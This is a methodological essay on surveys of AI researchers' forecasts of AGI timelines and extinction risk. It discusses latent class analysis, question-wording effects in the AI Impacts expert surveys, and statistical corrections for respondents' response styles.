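Researchers can also agree that AGI is inevitable but disagree about when it will arrive, with one expecting it in three years and another in 80. The finding links existential worry to a belief that AGI will come, but it does not show whether people with short timelines worry more than people with long ones.

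### The missing model of timelines

No one appears to have published a Bayesian latent class analysis of AI researchers' views on timelines, though existing studies each have some of what one would need. Bao surveyed enough AI researchers, but used maximum likelihood and didn't ask about timelines or loss of control. Field asked about control, but grouped the statements rather than the respondents. Rafe and colleagues carefully fitted and checked their classes, but used data from the general public and no priors. Grace and colleagues collected timeline and risk estimates from thousands of AI researchers, but showed many of them only some of the questions.

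More recently, researchers have used latent class analysis to study attitudes to using AI as a tool. In *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, Angelini and Lyrvall (2026) asked 3,785 PhD students in science, engineering and medicine, most of whom don't build AI, how comfortable they were with it in tasks such as writing an article or designing an experiment. They found four profiles. Students in the largest accept AI for finding and summarising literature but resist it in other parts of research.

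A Bayesian analysis would add most where the published results look more certain than they are. Rafe and colleagues give the Extreme Alarm class a share of 29.1%, with a 95% interval from 27.8% to 30.5%, but that interval assumes there are four classes. With five or seven, the most worried class would have a different profile and possibly a very different share. The same problem affects the estimate for sceptical AI scientists, whose share fell from 21% to 9.5% between two analyses of what seems to be one survey. With a prior on the number of classes, an analyst could report how often a recognisable sceptical class appears and how large it is when it does. The analyst would still have to fit the model twice, treating answers as categories and then as numbers, because a prior on the number of classes doesn't cover that choice.

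O'Donovan and colleagues may have the best existing data for a first attempt. Their 4,260 respondents rated at least eight agree-disagree statements, including that AGI is inevitable, that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and that the public worries too much about the risks. With four classes and eight five-option statements, the unordered model would have 131 parameters, which leaves about 33 respondents per parameter. It might show whether the AGI believers are one type or two, but not when they expect AGI, because the survey didn't ask for a year.

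## Experiments on question wording in forecasting surveys

In 2023, Grace and colleagues, unlike O'Donovan and colleagues, asked researchers for dates, and the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. In a latent class model, these wording effects can look like differences between people. Because Grace and colleagues assigned the wordings at random, an analyst can measure the effects and largely remove them.

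### The 2023 survey and its successor

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI after earlier editions in 2016 and 2022. It has since released the 2024 edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The wording contrasts in the 2023 survey are still useful because the largest of them appeared in every edition through 2023.

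Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do four tasks, drawn at random from a list of 39 that included folding laundry and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. They also estimated when AI would reach human-level performance in general, and how likely good and bad outcomes were. Smaller, randomly chosen groups rated how concerning 11 scenarios were, chose the pace of progress they would prefer, or judged an argument by Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous.

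AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Grace, explains that the survey software made nearly all these random choices independently. The exception was that each person saw date questions in only one format. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, so the gaps in the data come almost entirely from random assignment.

Wording doesn't always matter. When Grace and colleagues asked whether society should give AI safety research more priority, they showed half of the respondents an extra example of such research, on reducing bias in AI models. The two halves gave practically the same answers, and the researchers combined them.

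### Tasks against occupations

Some respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation of labor.

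The order of these dates is odd because an occupation consists of tasks. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same gap in the 2016 survey, where the 50% date for full automation was 122 years away, compared with about 45 years for high-level machine intelligence.

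Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but the questions about tasks and occupations differed in more than one word. Only people asked about tasks read an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. People asked about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case may have led them to give a later date in their final answer. They may also have pictured physical work, or the actual replacement of workers, although the instructions were to consider only what was feasible.

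A third method gave a date close to the earlier of the two. Respondents estimated what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending that pace forward gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 years for the direct question about tasks and 93 for the one about occupations. This method ignores any change in pace and covers one area at a time, so it doesn't prove that the earlier date is right, but it suggests that something about the occupation question produced unusually late answers.

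No respondent answered both questions, so the survey can't show whether the same person would give dates 69 years apart. An analyst who treated whichever date each person gave as their "timeline" would put many people in a late group simply because they had been asked about occupations.

### Years against probabilities

Half of the respondents answered the date questions in the fixed-probabilities format, giving the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half used the fixed-years format, giving the chance that the milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the last period was 40 years instead of 50, because Grace and colleagues kept an old mistake for consistency.

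With the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years away in the fixed-years format. The fixed-years format had also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, and gave both equal weight. This is reasonable for an average, but it makes the familiar date of 2047 a compromise between two sets of answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of a single median year, and suggests 2048 to 2103 as the most likely period for full automation.

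### Four questions about extinction

Every respondent was meant to answer two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. One asked for the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence on humanity, with probabilities for five outcomes that had to add up to 100%. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was one of the five. The other came in three versions, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The results in 2023 were as follows:

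| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run impact | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The mean estimate was 3.2 points higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the general outcome includes the narrower one and so must be at least as likely. If the wording made no difference, a gap of that size would arise by chance in fewer than one survey in a hundred. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

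The 100-year limit lowered the mean by 1.8 points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven. Many respondents may expect most of the danger within a century, or may have paid little attention to the limit.

The long-run question had the lowest mean, perhaps because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes and gave the worst one less than they would have if asked about it alone. The medians of all four questions still lie between 5% and 10%. AI Impacts therefore argues that the typical researcher in the survey gave at least a 5% chance to something like extinction. That conclusion seems sound for surveys that ask for percentages.

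The 5% estimate covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and AI Impacts acknowledges that the share of probability on literal extinction is unknown and may be low. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites January 2024 headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. With the survey's wording, someone who thinks AI will probably disempower people but not kill them could give the same answer as someone who expects everyone to die.

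### Percentages against "1 in X"

The largest wording effect comes from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The respondents were college-educated members of the public, not AI researchers. Those asked for a percentage gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 5%. Others first read the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues report a nearly million-fold difference for the risk from AI in particular.

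The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Someone who has just read the odds of being struck by lightning may realise how large 5% is, or may assume that the researcher wants a similarly low number. Neither set of answers clearly shows what respondents believe.

Grace doubts that AI researchers say 5% when they mean a tiny probability. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and thinks they must give a whole percentage would write 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange if only the answers around 5% were confused. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, even though they had presumably seen more examples of rare events.

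These are good reasons to think that most researchers wouldn't drop to 1 in 15 million, but only the same experiment on AI researchers could show whether they would. A partial effect would cause more problems for a latent class model than a uniform effect would. If the "1 in X" format moved half of the people who answer 5% to one in a million and left the other half at 5%, respondents would split into two groups that look identical in every survey that asks for percentages.

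### The dispute over three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same experts repeatedly. In one question, panellists read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it outcompetes any human software engineer. The panellists then predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched actual progress.

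The institute first presented the averages as probabilities, with a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. In late 2025, critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. The institute corrected the wording to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that rapid progress fits best, according to an update quoted in *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

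The distinction matters for sorting people into types. One expert might be certain that AI in 2030 will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of a transformation so obvious that the whole panel calls progress rapid, and a 77% chance that no one does. Both could answer 23%, and a latent class model would treat their answers as the same.

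Critics also objected that no option described less progress than the slow scenario, which already seemed ambitious to them. One co-author replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes too, in which case the "slow" option groups people who expect AI to stall with people who expect steady improvement. The co-author added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. This disagreement about what AI can already do is as much a problem as the missing option, because two panellists can expect the same AI in 2030 and still choose different scenarios.

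### The 5% and the 3%

The median researcher in the 2023 survey gave extinction or a similar outcome a 5% chance, while about 3% of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named existential risk as their biggest concern. The first figure is a typical probability estimate, and the second is a share of respondents. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% but worried more about misinformation, the first figure would be 5% and the second would be 0%.

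The 2023 survey contains both patterns. Of the 1,345 people who rated the 11 scenarios, 86% thought that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. This was the highest share, ahead of manipulation of public opinion at 79%. As in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, respondents were most concerned about harms that are already visible. The two surveys covered different populations, so there is little reason to expect their figures to match closely.

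O'Donovan and colleagues object that forecasting questions mask the diversity of researchers' opinions. Grace answers a related objection, that experts have no sound technical basis for such predictions. She accepts that the numbers are only rough estimates, but argues that they still refute what people used to claim, that nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk. She also argues that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway, so it is better to have the guesses of many informed people than the unstated guesses of a few.

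Her reply makes a convincing case for asking for forecasts, but it doesn't fully address O'Donovan and colleagues' concern about what a list of forecasting questions leaves out. Inaccurate forecasts can still help identify belief types, because a bad forecast can still reflect what someone believes. Instability is a more serious problem, since an answer that moves by decades when the question format changes is weak evidence of any belief. A questionnaire for latent class analysis should probably include both forecasts and ratings of several worries, to show whether people with high risk estimates also worry most about extinction.

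### Terms without a shared definition

Definitions of human-level AI vary between surveys. In a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the definition required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. This is a lower bar than outperforming people at every task, and it sets no limit on cost. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists sensitivity to framing among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

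Leaving a term undefined is worse, because each respondent then uses their own definition. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is inevitable without defining it. Suppose half the respondents take AGI to mean software that can do most office work, and half take it to mean a machine that can do everything a person can, including physical work such as plumbing. Even if they all expect the same technology, the first half will more often say that AGI is inevitable, that it will arrive soon and that existing methods are enough to build it. A latent class model would then sort the respondents into "AGI believers" and "AGI sceptics", even though the two classes differ only in how they define AGI.

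A survey can reduce differences in how respondents interpret a term by giving everyone the same definition, preferably with examples of what would and wouldn't count. Asking respondents afterwards which definition they had in mind is also useful, but the analyst can't treat their answers like randomly assigned question versions, because people who choose a demanding definition may also hold different beliefs about AI.

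### How question versions become false classes

Suppose that everyone holds the same mixture of views, and that half of the respondents get two date questions in the fixed-probabilities format while the other half get them in the fixed-years format. With fixed probabilities, 60% answer "before 2050" to each question. With fixed years, 20% do. Within each format, the two answers are unrelated.

Overall, 40% of people give an early answer to each question. If the answers were unrelated in the whole sample, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% would give two early answers. The actual figure is 20%, the average of 0.6 × 0.6 and 0.2 × 0.2. The extra four points come entirely from the shared format. A latent class model that ignores the format can reproduce them with an "early" class and a "late" class, each with half the sample.

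With three such questions, BIC would begin to favour the two false classes at about 300 respondents, and with five, at about 130. Most respondents in the 2023 survey gave at least five dates in the same format, four for tasks and one for human-level performance. The tasks differed from person to person, so an analyst would have to group similar ones, but a survey of this size could easily produce the false classes.

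The three versions of the extinction question are less of a problem. Each person saw only one, which the software chose independently of everything else. A version that affects a single answer can't create a relation between two answers, so it only adds noise, which makes real classes harder to separate.

Because respondents were randomly assigned to a version of the survey, a real belief type should be about equally common among people who saw either version. If 80% of an "early" class saw the fixed-probabilities format, the class is mostly a product of the questionnaire. Anyone who fits a latent class model to a survey with several versions should publish a table of class membership by version.

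### A model with version effects

Analysing each format separately would avoid the false classes, but it halves the sample and leaves the analyst to guess which class in one half matches which class in the other. A better remedy is to fit one model in which the answer profiles depend on the version and the class shares don't. If $v_{ij}$ is the version of question $j$ that person $i$ saw, the probability of that person's answers is

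$$P(y_i \mid v_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{J} \theta_{kj v_{ij}}(y_{ij})$$

The class share $\pi_k$ doesn't depend on $v$, because randomly assigning people a question version can't change how many of them hold a given set of beliefs. The Gibbs sampler needs only a small change. It counts the answers to each version separately when it draws a profile, but counts all respondents together when it draws the shares.

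As an invented example, suppose that 40% of researchers belong to a short-timeline class and 60% to a long-timeline class. Their chances of answering "before 2050" are:

| Format | Short-timeline class | Long-timeline class | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| Fixed years | 35% | 10% | 20% |

Someone who gives a late answer in the fixed-probabilities format has a 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10 probability of belonging to the short-timeline class, where 0.04 is the class share times the class's 10% chance of a late answer, and 0.40 is the overall chance of a late answer. In the fixed-years format, the probability is 0.26 / 0.80 = 0.33, because most people answer late regardless of class. A model that ignored the format would give both people a probability of 0.25.

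Estimating a separate profile for every version uses up data quickly. The 2023 survey had two definitions of human-level performance, two date formats and three extinction questions, which makes 12 combinations. Only about 97 people would have seen full automation in the fixed-years format together with the 100-year extinction question. The ordinal model offers a cheaper solution, in which each version moves everyone's answers up or down the scale by the same amount:

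$$P(y_{ij} \le r \mid \text{class } k, \text{version } v) = F(\tau_{jr} - \mu_{kj} - \beta_{jv})$$

Here $\beta_{jv}$ is the shift for version $v$ of question $j$, and is zero for the baseline version. For five date questions with four answer bands and two classes, separate unordered profiles would add 30 answer probabilities to the model. The shifts add only five parameters, or one if the analyst assumes that the format shifts answers to all five questions equally. However, these shifts are the same for every class, and classes may react differently to wording. People who have thought hard about timelines might give the same date in either format, while others might be easily swayed. An analyst can test this by letting the shift differ between classes and checking whether the fit improves enough to justify the extra parameters.

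Some questions also need identical wording for all respondents, so that analysts can match the classes in one half of the sample to those in the other. If every question had two versions, analysts could match classes only by their shares of respondents, which fails when two classes are similar in size. In the 2023 survey, the question on long-run impact is a natural choice for identical wording because nearly everyone answered it.

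Assuming equal class shares is safe only if the same kinds of people remain in each question format. Grace and colleagues found 196 participants whose probabilities fell over time and removed those answers, because the chance that something has already happened cannot fall. If one format confuses people more than the other, removing these answers could leave a different mix of people in each. Comparing the number of answers removed from each format would reveal the problem.

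A latent class model can estimate that 40% of researchers belong to the short-timeline class, but it can't establish which question wording is right. The class's typical date is later in the fixed-years format than in the fixed-probabilities format, so an accurate description of the class gives both dates.

### Cutting probabilities into bands

People tend to give probabilities in round numbers, so where the analyst puts the boundaries between bands matters more than it may seem. Grace and colleagues say in one place that between 41% and 51% of respondents answered "greater than 10%", and in another that this share answered 10% or higher. The second description must be correct. If 51% had answered above 10% on the loss-of-control question, the median would also be above 10%, but it was exactly 10%. If many people answered exactly 10%, the share who answered above 10% would be much lower.

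A sensible rule is to keep popular numbers away from the boundaries. The bands that Kestin and Soares used have a boundary at 5%, so two people who both believe in a chance of about 4.5% will land in different bands if one writes 4 and the other rounds to 5. The following bands avoid this:

| Band | Common answers inside it |
|---|---|
| exactly 0% | 0 |
| above 0%, up to 3% | 1, 2 |
| above 3%, up to 7% | 5 |
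| above 7%, up to 17% | 10, 15 |
| above 17%, up to 37% | 20, 25, 30 |
| above 37%, up to 63% | 40, 50, 60 |
| above 63% | 70, 80, 90 |

The bands are narrower at the low end because the difference between 1% and 5% probably reflects more disagreement than the difference between 46% and 50%. Zero has its own band because respondents may use it to mean "impossible" or "too small to bother with". Seven bands require six free probabilities per class for each question, so with a small survey the analyst would need to merge some of them. The analyst should then refit the model with slightly different boundaries and avoid naming any class that disappears when a boundary moves from 7% to 8%.

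An answer of 50% can mean that the outcomes are equally likely or that the respondent has no idea. The second meaning can distort averages. If one respondent in ten had no idea and wrote 50%, the other nine would need to average only 12.4% to produce the reported mean of 16.2%. Analysts can check for this by giving exactly 50% its own band and looking at how these respondents answer other questions. If they resemble people who said 40% or 60%, they probably meant it as a probability. If their other answers are scattered, or all in the middle, many of them probably didn't know. New surveys can avoid this problem by offering "don't know" as an option.

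The same verbal label can also stand for different probabilities in different questions. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), "unlikely" meant 21–40% in the question about explosive technological progress, but 10–40% in the question about whether AI systems will be able to explain their decisions. A respondent who put both chances at 15% would answer "quite unlikely" to the first and "unlikely" to the second. Analysts should treat the two scales as different, even though "likely" and "unlikely" appear on both.

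### Cutting dates into bands

The two formats for asking about dates produce different kinds of numbers, which the analyst has to put on a common scale. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers. The 50% date read from this curve is reliable if it lies between the answers, but it can be little more than a guess if it lies beyond them. For example, someone who gives chances of 5%, 10% and 20% for the next 10, 20 and 40 years has said very little about when the chance will reach 50%.

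A simpler approach, which requires no curve, is to choose one horizon, such as 20 years, and sort respondents by the probability they give to the milestone being reached by then: below 10%, from 10% to below 50%, from 50% to below 90%, or 90% and above. Respondents in the fixed-years format state this probability directly. In the fixed-probabilities format, someone who gives 8, 17 and 45 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% points belongs in the third band, because their probability at year 20 is between 50% and 90%.

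The boundaries now fall on the round numbers that people favour most. This is unavoidable because the fixed-probabilities group was asked only about 10%, 50% and 90%. The analyst can reduce the problem by treating answers that fall exactly on a boundary the same way in both formats, refitting the model with those answers moved to the neighbouring band, and keeping the version effects in the model to account for what remains.

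Bands also help with respondents who think a milestone will never arrive. Grace and colleagues recorded answers such as "never" and "infinity" as 100 million years. This is harmless when averaging probability curves, but it would make an average of the dates meaningless, and latent profile analysis of the raw years would probably produce a class consisting only of these respondents. On the 20-year scale, "never" belongs in the lowest band. If enough people give that answer, it should have its own band, because someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible may have little else in common with someone who expects it in 60 years.

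## Response styles that look like beliefs

A response style is a habit of using the answer scale in a certain way whatever the question, such as avoiding "strongly agree" on AI, taxes and food alike. Because it affects many of a person's answers at once, it can create false classes, just as a shared question format can. An analyst can measure the effect of a question version because the survey software records who saw which one, but there is no such record of response styles.

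| Style | Habit | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | choosing "agree" for almost any statement | raises averages and makes unrelated statements seem connected |
| End-point use | choosing the first or last option | spreads the answers out |
| Middle use | choosing the middle option | pulls averages towards the middle |
| "Don't know" | choosing "don't know" readily when the survey offers it | leaves gaps where there may be a weak opinion |

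Agreeing may take less effort than disagreeing. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* (2021) describes a theory in which people automatically accept a statement while reading it and need a second, deliberate step to reject it. In this theory, a tired or uninterested respondent skips the second step.

Response styles can create a correlation between answers that are otherwise almost unrelated. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas (2013), in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, cite a study in which the correlation between health consciousness and ethnocentrism fell from 0.28 to 0.02 after a correction for response styles. The correlation between health consciousness and quality consciousness, which plausibly go together, fell from 0.40 to 0.20. A correlation of 0.28 would have been enough to join two beliefs in Field's network diagram. However, a habit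 of agreeing would have made Field's "tool" statements correlate with the "agent" statements as strongly as with one another, so it can't explain why the statements formed two clusters.

People's response styles seem to be stable over time. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, who did not cover "don't know" answers, report that the other main styles were stable over a year and that the tendency to agree was stable over four. A style could therefore put the same people in the same class in two successive surveys, just as a belief would. Styles also appear in answers to factual questions, as *Response styles in factual items* (He and van de Vijver, 2016) found using an international survey of adult skills.

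Most studies find weaker response styles among more educated people, so AI researchers probably have weaker styles than the general public. But education is a poor substitute for measuring response styles directly. *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* (2022) followed one panel through several surveys and looked at agreeing, neutral answers, extreme answers and "don't know" answers. It found no age or education group that behaved consistently across the surveys.

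### Countries and languages

AI researchers come from many countries, but surveys of them are often only in English. According to Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, people who answer in a second language agree less, use the end points less and choose the middle more. Part of this evidence comes from a 26-country study by Anne-Wil Harzing, which she lists in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017). In an English-only survey, native speakers would therefore look more strongly worried or unworried than non-native speakers who hold the same views.

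Response styles also differ between countries. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite research in which respondents in Greece, Italy and Spain agreed more and used the end points more than those in England, Germany and France. In another study, country characteristics explained about 63% of the differences between countries in how much respondents agreed on average, and 75% of the differences in average end-point use. Social and demographic characteristics explained only about 1% to 5% of the variation between individuals in that study. Knowing where researchers live would help correct a comparison between countries, but it would remove only a small part of the style differences within a sample.

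### How one view becomes two classes

Suppose everyone in a survey agrees equally strongly with a set of statements about AI risk. Half of them choose the end point, "strongly agree", with probability 0.6 on each statement, and the other half with probability 0.1. Otherwise, everyone chooses "agree".

For each statement, 35% of the answers are at the end point. If the answers were unrelated, 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.3% of people would choose the end point on any two statements. The actual figure is 18.5%, the average of 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.1² = 0.01. A latent class model accounts for the difference with two classes of equal size, which an analyst would probably name "strongly worried" and "moderately worried".

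A small survey can produce this error. BIC would begin to favour two classes at about 90 respondents with three statements, and at about 40 with five. If most of the first half were native speakers of English and most of the second half were not, the analyst might also report that native speakers worry more about AI.

Classes that reflect response style rather than belief are easier to recognise when opinion is balanced. People who favour the end points then choose "strongly agree" on some statements and "strongly disagree" on others, while the rest stay near the middle. The first group forms a class with extreme answers in both directions, which would be odd if the class reflected a shared belief.

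Merging "agree" with "strongly agree" would remove the false classes in this example, because everyone would give the same answer. It would also hide real differences in conviction, and it would not correct for some respondents' tendency to agree with statements regardless of content or to choose the middle option.

### Are Bao's classes beliefs or styles?

Bao merged the "certain" and "likely" answers, so a preference for one over the other can't have shaped the five classes of AI scientists, but other response habits could have. A habit of giving high ratings would produce the ambivalent class, middling ratings the ambiguous class, and low ratings the indifferent class. These three classes make up 56% of the sample.

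The near-zero correlation between risk and benefit ratings is compatible with this reading, because a habit of giving high ratings could be hiding a negative correlation. As *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* explains, a tendency to agree makes positive correlations stronger and negative ones weaker. If the habit supplied 20% of the variance in both scores, an observed correlation of zero would conceal a real one of −0.25. Scientists who see more risk might then really see less benefit, and fewer would be truly ambivalent than the 41% suggests.

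Bao's other questions provide a better test of whether the ambivalent class consists mostly of habitual agreers. Scientists also rated 17 statements about science and regulation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and habitual agreers should agree more than the indifferent class with nearly all of them. The ambivalent class does agree more that AI applications will have unintended consequences (4.43 against 3.88), but it agrees less that society is prepared for AI's effects (1.96 against 2.46). Averaged over all 17 statements, the supportive class agrees most (3.42) and the sceptical class least (3.17). The ambivalent class averages 3.35 and the indifferent class 3.23, a small gap in the direction that habitual agreement would produce. Habitual agreement is therefore unlikely to be the main source of the ambivalent class.

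The ambiguous class looks more like the product of a response style. Its average answer is closer to the middle of the scale than the ambivalent class's on 16 of the 17 statements, and its mean distance from the middle is 0.65 points, compared with 0.79 for the ambivalent class. A habit of choosing answers near the middle would produce this pattern, but so would weaker opinions. Most of the differences on individual statements are also not statistically significant.

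These comparisons all rely on rating scales, so the same response habits may affect both sides of each comparison. Bao's question about whether citizens should have a say in AI rules was yes-no, so respondents could not favour the middle or ends of a scale. The ambivalent class still said yes more often than the indifferent class, but people who habitually agree may also habitually say yes.

Research field is one of the few relevant variables not measured on a rating scale. Compared with computer scientists, life scientists had 2.4 times the odds of being in the indifferent class rather than the ambivalent one. The simplest explanation is that people who work further from AI expect it to have smaller effects. Response style could also explain the difference, because Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that people use the end points of a scale more on topics that involve them personally. Computer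 scientists may therefore answer more forcefully about AI than life scientists do.

The ambivalent class probably contains many scientists who really expect both large benefits and large risks, but nobody can say how many of the 41% do. The original data would allow a sharper test, because the 17 statements could help measure each scientist's response style separately from the eight ratings that define the classes.

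### Balanced and reversed statements

The oldest remedy for habitual agreement is to word half of the statements so that agreeing expresses worry and half so that it expresses a lack of worry. A habitual agreer will then accept both "people will probably lose control of advanced AI" and "people will always be able to control AI". Habitual agreers still form a class, but their contradictory answers make it recognizable. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*, a review of measurement in diverse samples, recommends mixed wording because it reduces agreeing.

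Reversed statements don't reveal end-point use, since a person who favors the end points can still answer consistently by strongly agreeing with one statement and strongly disagreeing with its opposite. They are also hard to write. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas warn that people may interpret a reversed statement differently, in which case contradictory answers reflect confusion rather than a habit. Statistical corrections for wording may not solve the problem either. *Modeling Wording Effects* tested one and found that it did not help recover people's uncontaminated scores. Membership probabilities are also scores for individual people, so they need further checks even if the questionnaire is balanced.

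Changing the number of answer options is easier, but the evidence conflicts. The health disparities review reports that four-point and six-point scales, which have no middle option, reduce agreeing, end-point use and middle use. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite an experiment in which having a neutral option lowered end-point use but increased agreeing. In *Response style behavior*, Kieruj and Moors (2011) varied the scale from 5 to 11 options and found no effect on end-point use. Labelling every option seems to reduce end-point use but increase agreeing.

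### A separate factor for style

Researchers can also account for response style in the model without changing the questionnaire. Moors (2003), in *Diagnosing response style behavior by means of a latent class factor approach*, detected a tendency to choose the ends of the response scale in a Belgian survey of ethnic minorities by looking for it across two independent sets of statements. Using separate topics is important because a belief about one is unlikely to affect answers about the other.

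Morren, Gelissen and Vermunt (2011) refined the method in *Dealing with extreme response style in cross-cultural research*. For a survey with belief classes, a version of their model would be

$$P(y_{ij} = r \mid \text{class } k, E_i) \propto \exp(\alpha_{jr} + r\,\mu_{kj} + \gamma_j w_r E_i)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the analyst divides by the total over all answers so that the probabilities add up to one. $\alpha_{jr}$ is the general popularity of answer $r$ to question $j$. The class term $r\,\mu_{kj}$ moves answers steadily up or down the scale. $E_i$ is the person's level of end-point use, and $\gamma_j$ is how strongly it affects answers to question $j$. The weights $w_r$ specify how the style affects each answer. For five options, Morren and colleagues tried 1.25, −1, −0.5, −1 and 1.25, so a high $E_i$ makes both end points more likely. No belief can have this effect, because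 a belief that makes "strongly agree" more likely makes "strongly disagree" less likely.

They applied the method to the responses of 3,574 heads of household from the four largest ethnic minorities in the Netherlands to ten statements about Dutch society and family life, using continuous-style attitude scales instead of belief classes. Adding response style to the model took only 12 parameters and lowered BIC from 90,467 to 85,417. A more flexible version had three levels of style. Among people with the same attitude, moving up one level multiplied the odds of choosing "totally disagree" over "disagree" on one statement by about 20, and the odds of choosing "totally agree" over "agree" by about 10.

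These were real respondents whose true attitudes were unknown, so Morren and colleagues checked the results by comparing each person's estimated style with their share of end-point answers across the survey's 55 rating questions. The correlation was 0.81, though partly because the ten statements were among the 55. Their later study, *Exploring the response process of culturally differing survey respondents* (2013), adds evidence from interviews rather than rating scales. People who favoured end points and people who favoured the neighbouring options used different strategies to reach an answer.

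Correcting for response style can also make groups look more different, when the style had partly hidden a real difference between them. In the Dutch data, the correction increased the estimated difference between Surinamese and Turkish respondents on family life from 1.32 to 1.60 on the model's scale.

The most relevant evidence for belief types comes from *Identifying Unknown Response Styles* (van Rosmalen, van Herk and Groenen, 2007), which analysed how 3,840 men in five European countries rated the importance of nine values, such as security and excitement, on a nine-point scale. Its model puts each person in one class for values and another for response style. The table shows the model's fit by CAIC, a criterion like BIC with a slightly larger penalty, where lower is better.

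| Value classes | With one style class | With 11 style classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120,273 | 111,593 |
| 2 | 118,467 | 110,652 |
| 3 | 117,137 | 110,343 |
| 4 | 116,753 | **110,156** |
| 5 | 116,375 | 110,184 |
| 6 | 116,077 | 110,243 |
| 7 | 116,037 | 110,267 |

When the model had a single response style for everyone, its fit was still improving at seven value classes, the largest number tested. With 11 style classes, four value classes were enough. The additional value classes had probably reflected differences in how the men used the rating scale. Men in one style class (18% of the sample) gave 70% of their ratings as "very important", compared with 4% in another class (7% of the sample).

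One of the style classes, with 1.6% of the men, rated the things most people valued as unimportant and the things most people didn't value as important. Van Rosmalen and colleagues conclude that these men typically misread the direction of the scale. The same rate in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers would give about 44 people, enough to be mistaken for a small group of contrarians.

The method needs a questionnaire with statements on at least two loosely related topics, and the standard latent class packages don't include the model. Van Rosmalen and colleagues also assume that style and values are unrelated. If researchers who fear extinction choose end points because they feel strongly, a correction could treat part of their conviction as a habit. Schoenmakers, Bolsinova and Tijmstra (2025) report in *Distinguishing between models for extreme and midpoint response styles* that the estimates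 also depend on whether the analyst treats end-point use and middle use as opposites or as two separate habits. According to Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues in *Correcting for extreme response style*, few studies compare the available corrections, especially across cultures.

### Tree models

Tree models split each answer into steps. On a four-point scale, the respondent first decides whether to agree or disagree, then whether to do so strongly or mildly. In the usual version, belief determines the first step and response style determines the second. Debelak (2024), in *Investigating heterogeneity in IRTree models for multiple response processes*, credits these models to Böckenholt (2012) and De Boeck and Partchev (2012).

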